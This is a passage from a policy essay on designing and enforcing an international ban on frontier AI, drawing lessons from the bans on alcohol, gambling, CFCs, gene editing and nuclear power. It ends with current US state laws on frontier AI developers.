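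An AI agreement needs a way to end because most people who propose one eventually want the benefits of advanced AI. A fixed end date is easy to check, but companies would spend the last years preparing to race once it passed. A panel of experts could judge whether the danger had passed, but governments may not want to give outsiders that power. Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. These would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree, they could extend the limit for two years or end it.

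Under Finke's design, a government that wanted the limit to lapse would have a reason to reject every proposal. The public call that Browne signed would instead keep its prohibition in place until the conditions for lifting it were met. A cautious government might prefer the call's approach, but one that feared being trapped in a prohibition would prefer Finke's.

Finke would also let a member withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as when a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. Four months is roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. Other researchers examined 86 agreements and found that 72 per cent had notice periods at least about that long. After the notice period, a member that had secretly gathered 10,000 H100 chips could finish a large model within another four months. Finke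 would leave the clause out if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

### Countries that stay outside

Governments are still far from negotiating anything so detailed. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.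 The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Neither initiative is a ban. The Paris Call may help build a norm, but it has no penalties, and the two states whose rivalry matters most are absent.

If some countries agreed to a ban, developers could move to one that had not, much as companies have long shifted their profits to tax havens. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that in 2015 multinationals shifted 36 per cent of the profits they made outside their home countries to havens. A small country can gain a great deal by taxing foreign companies' profits at a low rate, and it has little reason to care about the revenue that larger countries lose. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent, which members could collect on profits that a haven had left untaxed. Four years later the United States weakened the agreement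 by pressing the other G7 countries, which agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main parts.

Moving a frontier AI project to another country would be harder than moving profits. Profits can be moved on paper, while the project needs chips, engineers and perhaps a gigawatt of electricity. The United Arab Emirates is building an AI campus planned for 5 gigawatts, but it depends on American chips whose export the US government has to license. Treaty members that controlled the supply of chips could refuse to sell them to a country that tolerated forbidden projects. This would not affect chips already there, so it would put much less pressure on a country that had stockpiled them before the ban than on one that started afterwards.

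Members could also apply the ban to their citizens abroad, as the American law on atomic weapons already does. Developers would also have reason to hesitate before building frontier AI in a country that ignores the treaty, because its government may also ignore contracts and may want to keep such a valuable system for itself.

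## Profitable activities that were banned: which bans lasted

Countries often stay out of treaties, and smugglers often break them, because the forbidden activity is profitable. Bans on profitable activities have a mixed record, though critics of an AI ban conclude that profit defeats prohibition. Americans repealed their ban on alcohol after less than 14 years and have spent six decades lifting their bans on gambling. But governments ended almost all production of ozone-destroying chemicals, which companies had sold at a profit for half a century. The United States also nearly stopped building nuclear power stations without banning them.

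### Alcohol

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which took effect in January 1920, banned making, transporting or selling alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Forty-six of the 48 states ratified it, but enforcing it was harder than enacting it. The federal government began with about 1,500 agents for a country of 106 million people, and people could make alcohol at home with sugar, yeast and a bucket. *From Prohibition to Regulation*, an article in the Milbank Quarterly, describes the law as "massively and openly violated", with alcohol easy to find in most of the country.

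Bootleggers did not publish sales figures, so economists have to estimate how much people drank during Prohibition from the effects of drinking. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, by Miron and Zwiebel, uses statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. It estimates that drinking first fell to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70 per cent over the next several years. Drinking hardly changed when the ban ended, and returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level during the following decade.

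The lack of change at repeal could mean that the ban had stopped working by then, that it had changed people's habits, or that people couldn't afford to drink more during the Depression.

Other estimates are less favourable to the ban. Mark Thornton's case against Prohibition, published by the Cato Institute, cites an earlier finding that people bought perhaps 20 per cent less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14. Thornton adds that drinking had been declining since 1910 and started to rise again in 1922. Jeffrey Miron later became more sceptical too. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the effect was modest and that the ban might even have increased drinking. Miron suggested that forbidding alcohol may have made it more attractive, or that black-market prices did not rise much because bootleggers could cheaply evade taxes and regulations.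 *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) compared deaths across states from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause. It found that the constitutional ban cut these deaths by about 10–20 per cent, while earlier state bans had little effect.

None of these measures is a good substitute for sales figures. Cirrhosis can take decades of drinking to develop, and arrests for drunkenness depend partly on how strictly the police enforce the law. Estimates for the later years of the ban therefore range from no reduction to about 40 per cent. Even by the most favourable early estimate, nearly a third of the drinking continued. Some public health officials would consider that a success, though it would be a failure by Yudkowsky's standard.

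#### Taxes and repeal

Taxes on alcohol supplied about a third of federal revenue before the First World War. Congress could afford to give them up under Prohibition because it had introduced an income tax in 1913, but receipts from that tax fell by about two thirds between 1930 and 1933. Donald Boudreaux and Adam Pritchard argued in 1994 that this shortfall explains the timing of repeal better than crime, since crime and open lawbreaking had been obvious for years. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and the states ratified it by December. Some rich opponents of Prohibition, including the industrialist Pierre du Pont, had hoped that alcohol taxes would replace taxes on their incomes. By 1934 alcohol taxes were again supplying about 9 per cent of federal revenue. Another reason for repeal was that many voters had come to dislike the law and the violence that came with it.

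Governments do not yet depend on taxes from AI companies, so a ban passed soon would not cause a comparable loss of tax revenue, but this could change. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a stronger chip, the H200, to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue, which gave the government a financial interest in relaxing its own export controls.

As with the online drug markets, the failure of Prohibition is better evidence about banning finished AI models than about banning the development of new ones. The police could not find every still in a cellar, but the ban did force the large breweries to close or switch to other products.

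### Gambling

The American states abolished their lotteries in the nineteenth century after a series of frauds, and in the 1890s Congress banned lottery tickets from the post and from trade between states. For nearly 70 years no state ran a lottery, though illegal lotteries called numbers games were popular in the cities. New Hampshire started a legal lottery in 1964 to pay for schools. Forty-five states now have one, and together they sell more than $100 billion of tickets a year. The states have reserved this business for themselves, and a company that ran the same game without the state's permission would still be breaking the law.

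Sports betting took longer to return. In 1992 Congress forbade states to authorise it, except for Nevada and a few others that already allowed some. New Jersey, whose casinos were losing customers, tried to legalise it anyway, and the sports leagues sued. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the federal law in *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018). The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) explains that the justices objected to Congress giving orders to state legislatures. They took no view on whether betting was harmless or impossible to suppress. SCOTUSblog notes that the majority left Congress free to regulate sports betting directly, but said that if it chose not to, "each State is free to act on its own".

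Congress did nothing, and nearly 40 states now allow sports betting. Commercial sportsbooks earned a record $16.89 billion in 2025, up 22.6 per cent in a year, according to Legal Sports Report's *Sportsbooks Make More Money From Slower Betting Growth In 2025*. The ban was struck down because of a constitutional flaw, but New Jersey challenged it, and many other states then legalized betting, because they expected to make money. Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill would not have the same flaw, because it would apply to developers directly instead of telling states what laws to pass.

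#### The same bet under another name

Sports betting has also returned as a financial product. On a prediction market such as Kalshi, a customer can pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a team wins and nothing if it loses. Kalshi argues that such contracts are "swaps", a type of financial contract regulated by the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). If Kalshi is right, state gambling laws may not apply.

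The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains how this became possible. Since 2000, exchanges have been able to list new contracts without the commission's approval. In 2010 Congress adopted a broad definition of swaps but let the commission block contracts on certain subjects, including "gaming". The commission banned all such contracts in its 2011 rules but did not define gaming. The ban still had some effect in 2020, when an exchange withdrew contracts on American football games after the commission's staff acted against them.

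Kalshi weakened the ban with a case about elections. The commission had stopped it from listing contracts on which party would control Congress, because it considered buying them to be gambling. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that the commission should have looked at the event behind the contract, and that an election isn't a game. A football match plainly is a game, but by then the commission was losing interest in enforcing the rule. In January 2025 it asked an exchange to suspend sports contracts during a review, the exchange refused, and the commission dropped the matter. Under new leadership it abandoned its appeal against Kalshi, and in February 2026 it withdrew a proposal to prohibit wagers on sports and politics (Bloomberg Government, *CFTC Withdraws Proposal Banning Prediction Market Sports Betting*, 2026).

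Exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025. Sports reportedly account for more than 85 per cent of trading on Kalshi.

Many states want to apply their gambling laws to these contracts, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether they can. In April 2026, one court ruled two to one that federal law overrides state law, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In August, another court sided with Nevada and held that trading the contracts is gambling, as CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* (2026) reports. That court thought Kalshi was unlikely to show that its sports contracts were swaps, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). In October, a third court decided that Tennessee's and Ohio's gambling laws can apply, according to ReadWrite's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Face State Gambling Laws* (2026).

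According to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*, the commission responded to the dispute in October by excluding licensed sportsbooks from the definition of "swap" and proposing to include event contracts. A bet on a match would then count as gambling if it were placed at a sportsbook, but as finance if it were placed on an exchange.

Later that month the federal government sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. The next day Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies. Vladeck expects the Supreme Court to settle the question (*262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, 2026). A prediction-market executive thinks the justices will take notice because the commission is opposing "a supermajority of state attorneys general" (quoted in Grigera Naón, *Prediction market exec says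 gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*, 2026).

An AI company could try the same thing by giving a forbidden system a different legal name, and its chances would improve if a friendly agency controlled the definition. A limit on compute would be harder to evade this way than a list of forbidden traits. Prediction markets show how much companies value being legal. Kalshi advertises on television, which a bootlegger could not do, and it has spent years in court defending its right to operate openly.

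### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

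The Montreal Protocol at first required members to cut production of the main CFCs by only half. Members tightened it repeatedly, agreeing that rich countries would stop production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a few exemptions. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and production of the chemicals the treaty controls has fallen by about 99 per cent.

Substitutes made it much easier to ban CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs. It knew how to develop other refrigerants but had little reason to do so while CFCs were cheaper. A ban would create a market for the new products, in which DuPont could expect to do well. The company announced its support for international limits in 1986. Its customers needed to keep food cold and did not care which gas they used. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the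 treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The treaty fits Koonin's rule that states keep agreements when they give up little.

The treaty also penalised countries that had not joined. Members could not trade the banned chemicals with them or, later, buy their products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. In the review by Hoffman and his colleagues, penalties of this kind seemed to help. A fund, which has since paid out more than $4 billion, helped developing countries switch away from the chemicals.

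Some people cheated anyway. In 2018 a team led by the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. Investigators from a campaign group found Chinese factories using it to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Other scientists later traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government promised a crackdown, and emissions had dropped sharply by 2019.

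The CFC ban gives supporters of an AI ban evidence that states can end a profitable industry and catch those who revive it. But the illegal trade had gone on for about six years, and scientists found it because the gas escapes into air that anyone can sample. Air measurements in Hawaii can't reveal a hidden training run. States also gave up no military advantage by banning CFCs.

### Cloning and gene-edited babies

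Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries soon outlawed human reproductive cloning, which means using the technique to make a baby. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34. Nobody has shown that a cloned person exists.

It's hard to tell how much of this the laws achieved. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers and got two live births, a rate that few doctors would accept in people. Nearly everyone who wants a child also has a better way to have one. Companies sell cloning where it is legal and some people want it. For example, an American firm will clone a customer's dog for about $50,000.

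Heritable gene editing is a harder test for a ban. It changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on, and it can be done with modest equipment. In 2020, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues examined the rules in 96 countries and found that 75 forbade doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none expressly allowed it.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. Scientists around the world condemned him. Chinese regulations forbade the work but set no criminal penalty for it, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). In 2021 China made implanting edited or cloned human embryos a crime punishable by up to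 seven years in prison.

Nobody has credibly reported another such birth, so the ban has mostly held. But a journalist, rather than the authorities, exposed the breach after the twins had been born. Several foreign scientists had known of He's plans and had not reported him. This case makes it look less likely that whistleblowers would expose secret AI research, as Scher hopes, though nobody had offered those scientists a reward.

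The market has also been too small to test the ban properly. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have an unaffected child by screening embryos instead of editing them. The market may grow if editing becomes safe and parents want it for other purposes. In 2025 Preventive, a start-up in San Francisco, raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

### Nuclear power

Jeffrey Heninger thinks ordinary regulation can stop a valuable technology without a formal ban. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he observes that Americans expected nuclear power to be the energy source of the future. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000, but its share has stayed at about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. Builders broke ground on a reactor in North Carolina in 1978, and no reactor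 begun later in the United States opened until 2023.

Heninger blames a "regulatory ratchet", in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding requirements until new power stations cost more than they could earn. He thinks this probably slowed American economic growth, but other industries kept innovating and life went on much as before. Writers such as Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett argue that a long ban on AI would require something like a global police state. Heninger answers that restraining nuclear power did not require one.

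Heninger also disputes the idea that research moves abroad when one country suppresses it. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities where skilled people, capital and customers have gathered over many years, and another country can't easily recreate these concentrations. Countries that still build nuclear power stations use reactor types that date from before 1970. He thinks governments can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop others from copying one. China's bitcoin miners did move abroad within months, but this doesn't contradict his view, because they took finished machines with them and had nothing left to invent.

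Economic conditions, as well as regulation, held back nuclear power. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973, interest rates rose, and coal was cheap. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 turned more of the public against the industry. France, which had little coal or gas, kept building and now gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. China has built more than 50 reactors. The American slowdown may have delayed better designs, but it did not stop other countries from using the existing ones.

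Nuclear power is also making a comeback in the United States, partly because of AI. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for its data centres from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up the approval of new reactors. The restraint seems to have lasted as long as the country could do without more nuclear power.

Like Belfield, Heninger thinks the small number of chip companies makes AI easier to regulate. He also points out that policymakers can't be sure AI will bring the promised riches, because people made similar promises about other technologies. That argument was more persuasive in 2023, when he made it, than it is now that hundreds of millions of people use AI every week. He admits that most historical pauses lasted about 50 years, so they provide little evidence about a permanent one.

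### What the lasting bans have in common

| | Private profit | Number of users | Substitute | Visibility | Moral disapproval | Value to states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alcohol** (ban collapsed) | Large | Tens of millions | Poor | Low, since people can make it at home | Strong, but the public was divided | High, as tax revenue |
| **Gambling** (bans collapsed) | Large | Tens of millions | Poor | Low for private bets, high for apps | Once strong, now weak | High, as revenue |
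| **CFCs** (ban held) | Modest for the main producers | Very many, mostly unaware of the gas | Good within a few years | High for factories, and scientists can detect leaks | Weak | Low |
| **Cloning and gene editing** (bans mostly held) | Small so far | Almost none | Good for most parents | Low until someone reports a birth | Strong and widespread | Low |
| **Nuclear power** (growth stopped in the US) | Uncertain | Few operators, but everyone uses electricity | Good where coal or gas is cheap | Very high | Strong among opponents | High where other fuel is scarce |
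| **Today's AI products** | Large sales, uncertain profits | Hundreds of millions | Weaker or older models | High for hosted services, low for copies | Much distrust, little revulsion | High |
| **Superintelligence** | None yet, but investors expect a great deal | None | Today's AI for most tasks | High with present methods, lower if training gets cheaper | Growing, mostly out of fear | Possibly decisive if its owner can control it |

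Profitability explains which bans lasted less well than critics suggest. Governments restrained CFC makers and nuclear companies even though both had large businesses. Moral disapproval does not explain the difference either, since churches campaigned against alcohol and gambling for generations, while hardly anyone had moral objections to the refrigerators that used CFCs.

Whether users noticed the ban and had a substitute fits the outcomes better. Drinkers and gamblers noticed the ban every time they wanted a drink or a bet, and many of them kept buying. The owner of a refrigerator didn't know which gas was in it, and a household whose electricity came from coal instead of uranium could still turn on the lights. Small-scale production also mattered, because thousands of people could replace any supplier the police caught. American governments also wanted revenue from drink and gambling,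 which gave the officials enforcing the bans a reason to end them.

By these standards, a ban on today's AI products looks likely to fail. A huge number of users would notice the loss at once, and people can keep copies of downloadable models, although older models would only partly satisfy customers who insist on the best.

Superintelligence looks more like the things that governments banned successfully. It has no users, only a few companies could try to build it, and permitted AI could meet most ordinary needs. But it would be more valuable to states than CFCs or cloned babies. France built reactors because it needed energy, and a government that expects superintelligence to decide the next war would have a stronger reason to ignore a ban. The lasting bans survived small violations, such as the Chinese foam factories and He Jiankui's three gene-edited children, but by Yudkowsky's standard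 a ban on superintelligence could not survive even a small one.

#### How much five cases can prove

Patterns are easy to find in a table of only five historical cases. If a coin toss decided whether each case had some feature, that feature would match the outcomes perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in 16. With six such features, the chance that at least one matched perfectly would be about a third. Some of the outcomes are also open to dispute. The ban on lotteries lasted nearly 70 years before it collapsed, longer than the bans on CFCs or gene editing have existed.

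The pattern also depends on which cases are chosen. People remember failed bans such as Prohibition and tend to forget technologies that nobody built. Including Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade would change the pattern too. The trade was very profitable, and British colonies depended on it, but Parliament abolished it in 1807 and the navy spent the next 60 years suppressing other countries' traders. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income each year. Supporters of an AI ban need an example of a government stopping an activity that made people rich, and this is the best one. But it shows how slow such a campaign can be, since about a quarter of all the enslaved Africans carried across the Atlantic were taken after Britain's ban.

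### Licensing and taxation

When Americans repealed Prohibition, they replaced it with extensive regulation, and the Twenty-first Amendment left the states free to make their own rules. Mississippi stayed dry until 1966, some states opened their own liquor shops, and most licensed private sellers. A licensed bar has good reason not to serve children or sell poisonous spirits because the state can close it, whereas a speakeasy was already illegal and had less to lose. Drinkers preferred legal suppliers, and bootleggers lost most of their business.

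The states took a similar approach to gambling. New York taxes the revenue of online sportsbooks at 51 per cent. According to Legal Sports Report, sportsbooks there earn more than $2.5 billion a year, so the state collects well over $1 billion. But such revenue can compromise a regulator. States that ought to protect people from gambling spend public money advertising their own lotteries.

#### The state laws on frontier AI

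American states have begun to regulate frontier AI developers, but less strictly than they regulate bars. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

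Illinois goes further by becoming the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which a regulator can't do just by reading the published version.

These laws mostly forbid dishonesty and retaliation, such as misleading the public about catastrophic risks or punishing an employee who reports one. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025 in the original RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored, but Governor Kathy Hochul had it removed as a condition of signing.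 In both states, even a narrow ban on releasing dangerous models was harder to enact than a requirement to disclose their risks.

The laws are also weaker than the licensing that replaced Prohibition. A shop in California needs a licence to sell beer, which the state can refuse or revoke, but a company needs no permission to train a frontier model there. Disclosure and audits directly address the danger that a company will hide a problem or ignore its own rules. But if the danger begins when someone builds the system, as Yudkowsky believes, these measures might only ensure that the company publishes a document before building it.

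The federal government may try to overturn even these rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, much as the federal government is now suing states to protect prediction markets. If the laws survive, officials will at least have a register of the largest developers, a record of their incidents and, in Illinois, auditors who know how the companies work, all of which a government would need if it later wanted to enforce a ban.
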